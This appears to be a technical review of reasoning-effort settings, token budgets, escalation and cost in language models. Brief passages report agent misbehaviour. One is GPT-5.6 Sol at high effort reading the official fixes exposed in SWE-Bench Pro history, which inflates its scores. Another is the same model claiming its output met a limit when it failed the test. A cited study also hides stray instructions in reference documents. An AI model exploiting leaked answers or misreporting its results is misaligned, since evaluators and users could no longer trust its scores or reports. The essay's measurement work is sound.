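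That conclusion is right for tight budgets, since 82.5% of Qwen3-8B's responses exceeded 256 tokens. It is too harsh for larger budgets, because the prompt asked the model to stay under the number, and a response of 735 tokens complies with a limit of 1,024. The lengths also give slopes of about 0.38 and 0.25, far above those for Qwen3-14B. The questions and the wording of the request both differed, and either could explain the gap. A caller could not rely on the number to limit the bill in either experiment.

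Training may be what is missing, since L1 did learn to follow stated budgets, whereas Qwen3 relies on the serving software to enforce them.

Stated budgets did little to limit reasoning on programming tasks either. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* covers seven small open-weight models and six sets of coding tasks, with at most 32,000 output tokens per response. Asking the models to use no more than 8,000 thinking tokens clearly reduced overruns in only one, OLMo3-7B, where the share of responses over that limit fell from 36% to 22%. In OpenReason-7B, overruns became more common.

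Instructions without a number had larger effects, some helpful and some harmful. One prompt told the models to skip step-by-step reasoning and briefly consider inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices. It reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that ran out of tokens before the answer from 21.4% to 3.6%, and accuracy hardly changed. For Qwen3-32B, which already rarely ran out of tokens, this prompt and a plain request for brevity lowered accuracy by 17 to 19 points.

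### Limits that software enforces

A model's output never exceeds its token cap, but a low cap can make the model score far below its ability. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and changed only the cap on generated tokens. Accuracy was 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024.

| Cap | Accuracy | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
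| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Most of the rise comes from more responses reaching their final answer, so the low scores are weak evidence of the model's mathematical ability. The right cap also depends on the reasoning mode. In a separate run with thinking enabled and a cap of 256 tokens, the model used all of them on reasoning, wrote no answer text and scored 8.4%.

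Inserting the end-of-thinking marker avoids this by leaving room for an answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* inserted it after 0 to 28,000 thinking tokens, in steps of 4,000, and left the rest of the 32,000 tokens for the program. This controlled length much more reliably than prompts did. It also raised CodeReason-7B's average accuracy by almost 20 points over unlimited reasoning, likely because 94% of the responses that used up all their tokens had fallen into a repetitive loop, so cutting them off lost little useful work.

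No single budget suited every model and task. OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning. On the hardest programming problems, the two larger Qwen3 models often kept improving as the budget grew, but on questions about what a short function does, they got most of the benefit from the first few thousand tokens. The researchers picked the best budgets after seeing the results, so a caller who has to choose in advance should expect smaller gains.

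Carlon and colleagues tested whether telling a model about the cutoff helps it use its tokens better. They enforced the same cutoff on Qwen3-14B with and without stating a budget in the prompt, and let the model write an answer each time.

| Benchmark and cutoff | Budget not stated | Budget stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 512 tokens | 41.8% | 39.9% |
| GPQA, 2,048 tokens | 53.4% | 53.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, 512 tokens | 58.7% | 60.7% |
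| MMLU-Pro, 2,048 tokens | 71.3% | 71.4% |

Only the two-point gain on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens is distinguishable from noise. In the nine-condition experiment, stating the actual cutoff was no better than stating a wrong one (difference −0.2 points, 95% interval −1.0 to +0.6).

### Do effort levels set a ceiling or multiply the reasoning?

Researchers disagree about how a trained effort level affects reasoning length. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six short tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgments about causes. They tested whether the length of a model's reasoning tracks the time people take on the same problems, and found that it did, about equally well at every level. But changing the level changed the length very little. On arithmetic, mean length at high effort was about 1.0 times mean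 length at low effort. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting is an upper limit on reasoning, and that the model learned in training how long to reason about each problem below that limit.

Sun and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their tests, effort behaves "like a fixed multiplier on computation". Two of their four benchmarks are agent tasks, in which a model works in many steps and calls tools. The two papers could therefore be reconciled if effort has little effect within one response but a large effect on the number of steps an agent takes.

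The number of steps explains part of the difference. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, higher effort raised the average run from 14.7 model calls to 28.4. But the charge for output rose from about $0.10 to $0.64 per task, so each call also produced roughly three times as much output.

The results of Carlon and colleagues are stronger evidence against this explanation, because they used the same two gpt-oss models as Hu and Wang and only single responses. On GPQA, these shares of runs had finished reasoning within 512 tokens:

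| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 70% | 16% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78% | 29% | 4% |

So effort can greatly change the length of a single response. The more important difference is probably how much optional work a question offers. A model that has added two small numbers has little left to check, while a graduate-level science question leaves room for alternative approaches and repeated verification. A rough formula covers both cases:

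L = a + e · b

Here a is the work the model does at any effort level, b is the optional work the question allows, and e rises with the effort level. When b is close to zero, as in simple arithmetic, the ratio of work at high effort to work at low effort is close to 1. When b is much larger than a, that ratio approaches the ratio of the two e values, and effort looks like a multiplier. I mean this as a description of the pattern and have not fitted it to data.

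The responses of DeepSeek's model to AIME 2026 problems more than doubled in length from effort 25 to full effort, although effort 25 already allowed far longer responses on harder problems. If the setting were only a ceiling, raising it would not change responses that ended on their own well below the limit.

The cost of a higher effort level therefore depends on the caller's workload. A ratio measured on arithmetic would badly underestimate the extra cost on science questions. Adding a number to the effort level doesn't help much. When Carlon and colleagues combined the two in gpt-oss and stopped the reasoning at 512 tokens, 10 of 12 comparisons showed no clear difference in accuracy from the effort level alone.

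### Comparing runs after the same number of tokens

A matched-horizon comparison evaluates two runs on the same question after the same number of thinking tokens. It can show whether a setting makes early reasoning more useful or only makes the model stop sooner, which the accuracy–efficiency frontier can't show.

For gpt-oss, Carlon and colleagues did this as follows:

1. The model reasons at low or medium effort until it stops by itself, after L tokens.
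2. It reasons about the same question at high effort, and the software keeps only the first L tokens. If this run stops before L tokens, the software keeps all of its reasoning.
3. The software closes both reasoning blocks, puts both in the same prompt context and takes the answer option with the highest probability.

They repeated this three times per question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

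| Model and benchmark | Low, finished | High, stopped at that length | Medium, finished | High, stopped at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA | 55.9 | 41.4 | 64.9 | 47.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro | 64.2 | 43.3 | 72.4 | 54.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 65.0 | 41.4 | 68.5 | 44.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro | 75.5 | 49.2 | 79.1 | 54.9 |

The lower effort level is ahead by 14.5 to 26.3 points. The gap is about the same when the model writes out an answer instead of having the software read the option probabilities. On open-ended competition problems, with only one run per question, the gap is 33.5 to 42.0 points.

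These gaps don't show that low-effort reasoning is better token for token. The low-effort run chose the stopping point, so the comparison sets a finished argument against an interrupted one. To separate the two effects, the researchers also compared the runs at a fixed 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which of the two had finished. The total gap is then a sum:

total gap = Σ (share of pairs in a group × accuracy gap within it)

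Lower effort gives better early answers mainly because the model commits to an answer sooner. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, low effort led high effort by 19.0 points at 512 tokens. Pairs in which only the low-effort run had finished contributed 15.8 of those points, pairs in which neither had finished contributed 3.2, and pairs in which both had finished contributed nothing. In all eight comparisons, finishing sooner was the largest source of the lead, and the accuracy gap between two unfinished runs was never clearly different from zero.

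A lower effort level suits a tight deadline better than a high one, because at high effort the model spreads its reasoning over a much longer response and the cutoff interrupts it. When there is time to finish, high effort can still be more accurate.

### A plain request to be concise

In the experiment with nine conditions, asking Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and answer early shortened its median reasoning by 37%, about twice the effect of any stated budget. This instruction was also the only one with a clear benefit at 512 tokens after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

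| MMLU-Pro, stopped at 512 tokens | No instruction | Concise |
|---|---|---|
| Finished with a correct answer | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Accuracy of all runs | 59.7% | 63.5% |
| Accuracy where neither run had finished | 45.4% | 48.2% |

Much of the gain again comes from finishing sooner. But the last row shows an improvement of 2.7 points before rounding (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0) in pairs where both runs were still reasoning. The software removed the instruction from the prompt before reading these answers, so the difference must come from the reasoning itself. The model seems to have reached useful conclusions earlier.

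The benefit doesn't last as the token limit grows. At 2,048 tokens, the gain in overall accuracy was 1.0 point and uncertain. In a separate and less carefully recorded experiment, the concise prompt lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 2.1 points at 8,192 tokens and by 2.7 at 16,384. It made no clear difference on GPQA at any of the four limits. Asking for brevity therefore has much the same tradeoff as lowering the effort level, since it improves answers when the token limit is tight but may worsen them when it isn't.

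### Early answers that are wrong and confident

At lower effort levels, gpt-oss picks the right option more often at a given length, but when it is wrong, its probabilities give almost no sign of the error. Carlon and colleagues examined the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It was below one in 10,000 for 80% to 100% of the wrong answers from finished low- and medium-effort runs, but for at most 25% of those from interrupted high-effort runs.

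Two common scores weigh this differently. Log loss is −ln q, where q is the probability given to the correct option. It has no upper limit, and is 1.4 when q is 25% and 9.2 when q is one in 10,000. The interrupted high-effort runs had better log loss in all eight comparisons. The Brier score adds up squared errors in the probabilities, which limits the penalty for any single question. The lower effort level had better Brier scores in seven of eight comparisons, five of them clearly.

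Finishing the chain of thought may contribute more to the overconfidence than low effort does. A finished chain usually states its answer, so the model then only has to copy a letter. The model would probably be just as certain of a wrong answer after finishing a high-effort chain. In either case, software that uses these probabilities to decide which questions need more reasoning would miss most of the errors.

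Reasoning for longer after a bad start also helps only to a limited extent. The researchers took Qwen3-14B responses that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them at 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens and had the model continue from there. It was right 20% to 30% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 27% to 38% of the time when it could reason for tens of thousands more tokens. With the extra reasoning, it still returned to the original wrong answer in 37% to 51% of cases. Telling the model how many tokens remained did not consistently help.

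### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of a length control needs more than final accuracy and mean tokens. Verma recommends reporting the configured limit, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of responses that hit the limit and the conditions under which generation stops. Thinking tokens and answer tokens should have separate counts. Carlon and colleagues add four measurements at each deadline:

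- the share of runs that have finished with a correct answer
- the accuracy of the answers when the software stops unfinished runs
- the difference in accuracy between settings when both runs are unfinished
- the probability that the model gives to the correct answer

Adherence results also need a baseline without the control, because a budget that nearly every ordinary run meets will otherwise look like a success. For effort levels, the useful figure is the ratio of reasoning lengths between levels, reported separately for each kind of task.

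Accuracy can't replace measurements of reasoning length. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote and revised programs that control simulated robots. After two rounds of feedback, average success was 74% at low effort, 81% at high and 74% at xhigh. These scores could come from a model that reasoned for about as long at every level, or from one that reasoned far longer at xhigh without benefit. Lowering the effort would save almost no tokens in the first case and a great many in the second.

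## Does more reasoning help on the task at hand, and can anyone tell beforehand?

A caller who knows exactly what an effort level does may still not know whether a particular task needs it. Escalation avoids most of that guesswork by starting every task at low effort and switching to high effort only after a check finds the first result wrong.

Sun and colleagues make the best case for predicting how much reasoning a task needs. Their experiments cast doubt on whether high effort is always at least as good as low, and on whether models can judge how much effort they need. A caller with an important task therefore may not be able to rely on choosing the highest effort level or on letting the model choose.

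Sun and colleagues tested eight models on AIME 2026, GPQA-Diamond and two sets of agent tasks: 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent repairs real software projects. They ran each model at three to five settings with everything else fixed. At each setting, the model answered each AIME problem ten times and each GPQA question four times, but attempted each agent task only once. They counted the tokens in every model call and applied the providers' prices. Their totals include input tokens, which are a large part of an agent's cost because every call includes the growing history of the run.

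The table shows the success rates of four models in percent, at the lowest setting with any reasoning and at the highest setting tested.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 81.8 → 90.0 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 91.0 → 93.1 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 → 97.3 | 78.8 → 90.0 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
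| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 84.2 → 94.3 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 54.5 → 70.5 |

All four gained on the single-answer questions. The agent results are mixed, and the SWE-Bench Pro scores are uncertain by about 14 points either way because they cover only 44 tasks.

### Tasks lost at higher effort

A higher average can hide losses on individual tasks. Inkling solved 16 more GPQA questions at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four attempts on five questions it had solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, every model lost at least one task between its lowest and highest levels. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five new tasks and failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

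This doesn't show that more reasoning made any of those eight tasks harder. An agent run twice at the same level will also solve somewhat different tasks each time. If 40 of the tasks had a 70% chance of success at both levels, about 40 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 8 would go from success to failure by chance. Thirteen fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as eight to five more than half the time.

Sun and colleagues looked for the same effect in published runs on DeepSWE, which include four attempts at each effort level on 113 tasks. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four attempts at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 when effort rose from high to xhigh. But luck can also produce such losses. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 59% chance of solving it at least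 once in four attempts and a 41% chance of failing all four. About 24% of such tasks would count as lost even if the effort level made no difference.

In a footnote, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance. A customer who buys one high-effort run may, as they say, fail where a low-effort run would have succeeded, but their data don't show that the extra effort caused the failure.

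### Where the extra money goes

The evidence on cost is stronger. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. On Terminal-Bench, the increase was 2.5-fold for the same model and 3-fold for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest increase for any model and benchmark was 42-fold. In hindsight, low effort was enough for these tasks, so the ratios measure wasted spending rather than the typical cost of using a higher effort level.

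Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning disabled as at low effort on agent tasks that it solved at every level. Without reasoning, it made 21.5 model calls instead of 5.4, and the charge for rereading its history exceeded the savings on reasoning.

Agents spend part of the extra effort checking their work. On Terminal-Bench tasks that it passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 verification steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. Extra checks don't always catch errors. On the dna-insert task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the benchmark's test. The low-effort run had passed.

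High effort also made the models search more for existing answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment can expose each project's history, including the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success fell from 77.3% to 59.1% at xhigh and from 61.4% to 59.1% at low, eliminating its 16-point gain from higher effort. At their highest effort level, all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower in the corrected environment, so scores from the original environment are poor evidence that more reasoning helps.

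### Escalation and its fair rival

In Sun and colleagues' version of escalation, which they call naïve laddering, the model makes one attempt at its lowest reasoning level. If that attempt fails the benchmark's tests, the model starts over at its highest level, and the caller pays for both attempts. The researchers calculated this method's results from their recorded runs.

On Terminal-Bench, escalation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4% compared with always using the highest effort level. Kimi K3 rose from 73.0% to 84.3% at 30.5% lower cost. All eight models solved more tasks, but four cost more, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose cost rose by 88.3%. On the other benchmarks, the median saving was 25.3% for AIME, 41.5% for GPQA and 15.5% for the corrected SWE-Bench Pro.

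Sun and colleagues also priced the user's waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. This raised the saving for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.3% and turned GPT-5.6 Luna's 8.2% cost increase into a 5.1% saving. The calculation assumes the user does nothing else while the agent works.

Escalation matched or exceeded the highest level's success in every case, but this was guaranteed because it keeps every success from the first attempt and uses the highest level's result for all other tasks. It also gets a second attempt and a reliable check, which the fixed level doesn't, so a fairer comparison would be with two checked attempts at the same level.

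Let p_L and p_H be the chances of success at low and high effort, and c_L and c_H the costs of an attempt. If attempts are independent, escalation has

success = 1 − (1 − p_L)(1 − p_H)

cost = c_L + (1 − p_L) · c_H

It is cheaper than a single high-effort attempt when c_L / c_H < p_L. For example, if a low-effort attempt costs a quarter as much as a high-effort one, it has to succeed more than a quarter of the time.

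Suppose a low-effort attempt costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time, while a high-effort attempt costs $4 and succeeds 80% of the time. The table gives two versions. In one, every task has these chances of success. In the other, half the tasks always succeed at either effort level, and the rest succeed 20% of the time at low effort and 60% at high.

| Policy | Mean cost | Success, tasks all alike | Success, half easy and half hard |
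|---|---|---|---|
| One high attempt | $4.00 | 80% | 80% |
| Low, then low | $1.40 | 84% | 68% |
| Low, then high | $2.60 | 92% | 84% |
| High, then high | $4.80 | 96% | 92% |

When tasks are equally difficult, even two low-effort attempts succeed more often than one high-effort attempt, so a higher success rate than a fixed effort level achieves is weak evidence that changing levels helps. When difficulty varies, a task that fails the first attempt is probably hard, and raising the effort helps much more than repeating the low-effort attempt. Two high-effort attempts still succeed most often.

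The check also has to be reliable. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers, escalation's success rate in the mixed case falls from 84% to 79%, which is lower than the rate for a single high-effort attempt.

Sun and colleagues ran this comparison on the DeepSWE data. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the mean cost per task in brackets. For GLM-5.2, "low" means its high setting and "high" means its max setting. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the cost of each additional task solved by making two high-effort attempts instead of escalating.

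| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high | Cost per additional task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) | $9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) | $127 |
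| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) | $16 |

Two high-effort attempts solved the most tasks for every model, but escalating from a cheap first attempt to a high-effort one cost 10% to 38% less. For GPT-5.6 Sol, escalation is the better value unless solving a task is worth more than about $73. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap first attempt almost never works, and two high-effort attempts are the better value whenever solving a task is worth at least $1.

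*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, also suggests that much of the gain from escalation comes from having another attempt. The study kept each model's effort setting fixed and let it submit answers repeatedly. Between the first submission and the best level reached, success rose by 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, which is as much as most of the gains from escalation. Models improved even when they weren't told whether a submission was correct. However, the scoring gave credit if any submission was right, and a real user couldn't get that benefit without a way to check the answers.

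### Choosing a level before starting

Many tasks have no reliable way to check the answer, so someone has to choose the effort level in advance. To estimate how much a perfect choice could gain, Sun and colleagues used an oracle router, which sees all the results and then picks the cheapest successful run of each task. It overstates what prediction could achieve because it also benefits from luck. If a task had a 50% chance of success at each of five levels, the oracle would find a success 97% of the time, even though no level was better than another.

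In self-routing, the model reads the task and selects the lowest effort level that it predicts will succeed. Self-routing had no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random. With Kimi K3 on the original SWE-Bench Pro, it matched the random policy's 79.5% success rate and cost 3.1% less.

The model's hidden states contain more information than its stated choice. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on these states to predict success before the model wrote anything. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.78 at low effort and 0.64 at high effort. A more complex classifier raised the high-effort figure to 0.76. Using such predictions to choose among several models cut costs on the MATH benchmark by up to 70% while matching the best single model's accuracy.

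The same hidden states predicted how hard people find a problem much better than they predicted how often the model solves it. At high effort, the rank correlations were 0.83 and 0.40. A model that sets its effort level by how hard a question looks may therefore be using the wrong measure.

Even a perfect forecast of success would not settle the choice. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* defines the benefit of reasoning as a difference between two probabilities, as *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) sets out:

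benefit = P(wrong before, right after) − P(right before, wrong after)

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of two questions correctly without reasoning, and reasoning raises the chance to 80% on the first but leaves it at 20% on the second. Only the first question is worth the reasoning tokens, but the two look equally hard beforehand.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's stated confidence reflected how hard a forecasting question was but did little to predict whether reasoning would change the answer. The spread of the answers the model gave before reasoning was a better predictor. *Ares* (2026) instead trains a small separate model to choose the effort level for each step of an agent's work.

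### Hard questions and useful reasoning

Extra compute also helps more on some hard tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on total tokens, including input and tool use as well as reasoning, far above the usual level. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points on the hard version of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

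*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares responses of different lengths to the same math problem, using 64 responses sampled for each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500 from three small Qwen3 models. Length mattered mainly on problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On these, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses and lower for shorter or longer responses.

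Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a problem that the model solves 95% of the time leaves little variation in correctness for length or anything else to explain. The comparison also doesn't show the effect of length itself. A response may be long because the model has already gone wrong, in which case cutting it short wouldn't produce a right answer.

Their training experiments are better evidence about cause. With y = 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, they rewarded one set of models for brevity and another for length:

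r = y − L / L_max and r = y + L / L_max

After Qwen3-1.7B was trained to give shorter responses, it became more accurate on many problems that it had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. A rule that gives harder problems more tokens would have lengthened its responses to those problems.

Both rewards also had side effects. Under the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B's responses got shorter at first and then longer again, mostly because its wrong responses got longer. He and colleagues suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a valid solution. Under the length reward, the later increases in length coincided with more repetition.

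For each problem, CARE splits 16 sampled responses into a shorter and a longer half, then rewards brevity if the shorter half is more accurate and length if the longer half is. Training with CARE raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 52.7% to 57.4% and cut its mean response length from 11,078 tokens to 6,907. But training with a reward for correctness alone reached 54.8% with 7,767 tokens, so the length rule accounts for only about a fifth of the reduction in tokens.

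### Giving up on some questions

On some questions, no practical amount of reasoning helps. In *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer each olympiad-level mathematics problem in the Omni-Math set 16 times. They called a problem unsolvable for that model if all 16 answers were wrong. The model used almost as many tokens on these problems as on those it solved at least once.

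The BET method trains the model to give up early. The model first states its chance of success and the budget it expects to need. If it then abstains, it receives a small reward when every attempt in its group of 16 failed or abstained. If any attempt succeeded, it receives a much larger penalty. Correct answers earn the most, and short ones earn a bonus on problems the model solves often enough.

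After training, the model used 91.6% fewer tokens on the unsolvable problems and gave up on them 85.7% of the time. On problems it had sometimes solved, it used 70% as many tokens as before. Across four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.9% while mean thinking tokens fell from 10,500 to 4,600, even though the scoring counted every abstention as wrong.

Labeling a problem "unsolvable" because a model failed it 16 times is risky, since a problem with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Giving up on such a problem is sensible for a caller who needs one answer now, but a caller with a reliable check could make 50 attempts and get at least one success 92% of the time. Abstaining could still help that caller by indicating which questions to send to a stronger model, and it needs no separate check.

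### When longer reasoning hurts

The idea that more reasoning can lower accuracy became prominent in mid-2025 with *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built simple tasks with misleading material. In one, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, inserted irrelevant probability statements, and asked how many fruits it had; the correct answer was always two.

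When the researchers requested more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on these questions fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. In a separate experiment, they sampled five responses per question without requesting a particular length, then ranked them from shortest to longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was about 70% for the shortest responses and 30% for the longest.

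The results from requesting different reasoning lengths are better evidence of harm than the ranking of natural responses by length. That ranking has the same weakness as He and colleagues' comparison, because confusion can cause longer reasoning as well as result from it. On the study's logic puzzles, most models did worse in their longer natural responses, but requesting more reasoning raised accuracy for several of them. Gema and colleagues also found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and giving models a few worked examples largely removed it on a task about predicting students' grades.

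Later work supports a narrower version of the claim, that more reasoning lowers accuracy mainly when the prompt contains distracting material. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added misleading text to questions from existing benchmarks and found that accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. Without the added text, the results were mixed. They too compared responses by natural length. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) hid stray instructions in reference documents and switched thinking on and off, which is a cleaner test. Thinking lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters, but the pattern didn't hold for larger models with a different architecture.

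Newer evidence, however, suggests that more reasoning helps with deduction. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on long chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points, and accuracy at medium and high effort was almost perfect on chains of up to 1,024 links. At 2,048 links, accuracy at high effort was 94% on the original wording but only 65% on an equivalent one. None of these studies reran the 2025 tasks on current models, so they can't show whether the original effect has disappeared.

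### What would settle the question

Researchers need many runs of a task at both effort levels to show that higher effort lowers the success rate on it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 60%, they need about 80 runs per level, and the DeepSWE data has four. GPT-5.6 Sol's xhigh attempts in that data cost at least $3 each, so running all 113 tasks 80 times would cost over $27,000 at xhigh alone.

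A design that needs fewer runs would repeat only the tasks that seemed to change, both losses and gains, and count only the new runs. Low effort would still do better on the tasks lost at higher effort if higher effort really harms them, but not if those losses were due to luck.

The same runs could test the predictors. Each predictor would choose an effort level for new tasks before any results were available, and its score would be the net benefit after subtracting the cost of the tokens. The comparison should include a fixed middle level, random assignment, escalation, and two attempts at the same level. Escalation should rely on a check that a real caller would have, such as a project's existing tests, and the benchmark's hidden tests should determine whether the final answer is right.

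## What a depth setting changes besides depth

Raising the effort level increases a request's chance of success and its cost, but it also affects how an agent works, how long the user waits and how much the rest of the conversation costs. The case for escalation leaves out these other effects. Without them, a caller could raise the level for one difficult request and lower it again for the next.

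### Tools, checks and replies

Anthropic's effort parameter applies to every token the model writes, not only its thinking. Anthropic says that at lower levels Claude makes fewer tool calls, combines several operations into one call and starts work without explaining its plan. At higher levels it may describe the plan first, summarize its changes in detail and write more code comments. A caller who lowers the effort to save thinking tokens may therefore also get a less careful agent. When working from a long agent prompt at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early.

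High effort can add work that the caller didn't expect. At levels such as xhigh and max in a coding product, Anthropic observed Claude Fable 5.2 starting subagents (separate model runs) to review its own work. Fable 5.1 didn't do this when given the same work. These extra runs can make up much of a session's cost, so moving to the newer model can raise the bill even at the same effort level.

On Fable 5.2, the effort setting hardly changes the length of the final reply, and Anthropic advises customers to control length through the prompt. But length instructions can have side effects too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to the company's coding agent Claude Code on April 16, 2026, that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had seen no harm in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests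 then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction after four days.

### One name, different amounts of thinking

Effort levels with the same name can come from different training, so "high" on one model isn't necessarily equivalent to "high" on another. Sun and colleagues point out that Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget set for each problem, and that on agent tasks the text of tool calls counted toward that budget. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a continuous effort value and a penalty for each token. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek distilled specialist models trained with different length penalties and context windows.

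Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests commercial models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. Output rose 11-fold, from 13.1 million tokens at low effort to 143.7 million at max, and the score rose from 58 to 66. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used slightly fewer tokens at medium than Fable 5.1 did at low. The gap in token use between providers can be larger at max effort. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same score at that level, but Astra averaged 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 averaged 78,000 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

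Later figures from Artificial Analysis, on a newer version of the index, cover all five levels of GPT-6 Astra:

| Level | Score | Output tokens (millions) | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| high | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 |
| xhigh | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 96.5 |
| max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 200.4 |

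Raising the setting from medium to high increases token use by 41% but makes the wait for the first word of the answer six times as long. The two measurements may use different prompts, which could explain part of the mismatch. Still, for someone chatting with the model, a 37-second wait may matter more than the extra cost.

The amount of thinking also varies between requests at the same level. Anthropic warns that no level guarantees a thinking block. Even at max, the model can skip thinking when a request only returns the result of a tool call, and it tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer.

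*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) gives an example of this variation. Claude Sonnet 5 answered the 30 problems of AIME 2026 five times each at high effort, and 9 of the 150 calls reported no thinking tokens. On one problem, the cost of a call ranged from less than a tenth of a cent to 39 cents. The cheap answers were wrong and the expensive one was right. So a caller who selects high effort may still get an answer with almost no reasoning behind it.

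### Changing the level during a conversation

Each new request in a conversation includes everything that came before. With prompt caching, providers keep the KV cache for that text between requests so they don't have to process it again, and they charge much less for the cached part. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million for tokens read from the cache.

Prompt caching works only if the beginning of the prompt stays the same. Anthropic's software writes the effort level into the prompt, so changing the setting for the whole request can invalidate the cache. Anthropic demonstrates this with three questions to Claude Opus 5.5 about one passage. The first two requests used medium effort, and the second read 3,546 tokens from the cache. The third used low effort, read nothing from the cache and had to store the 3,546 tokens again.

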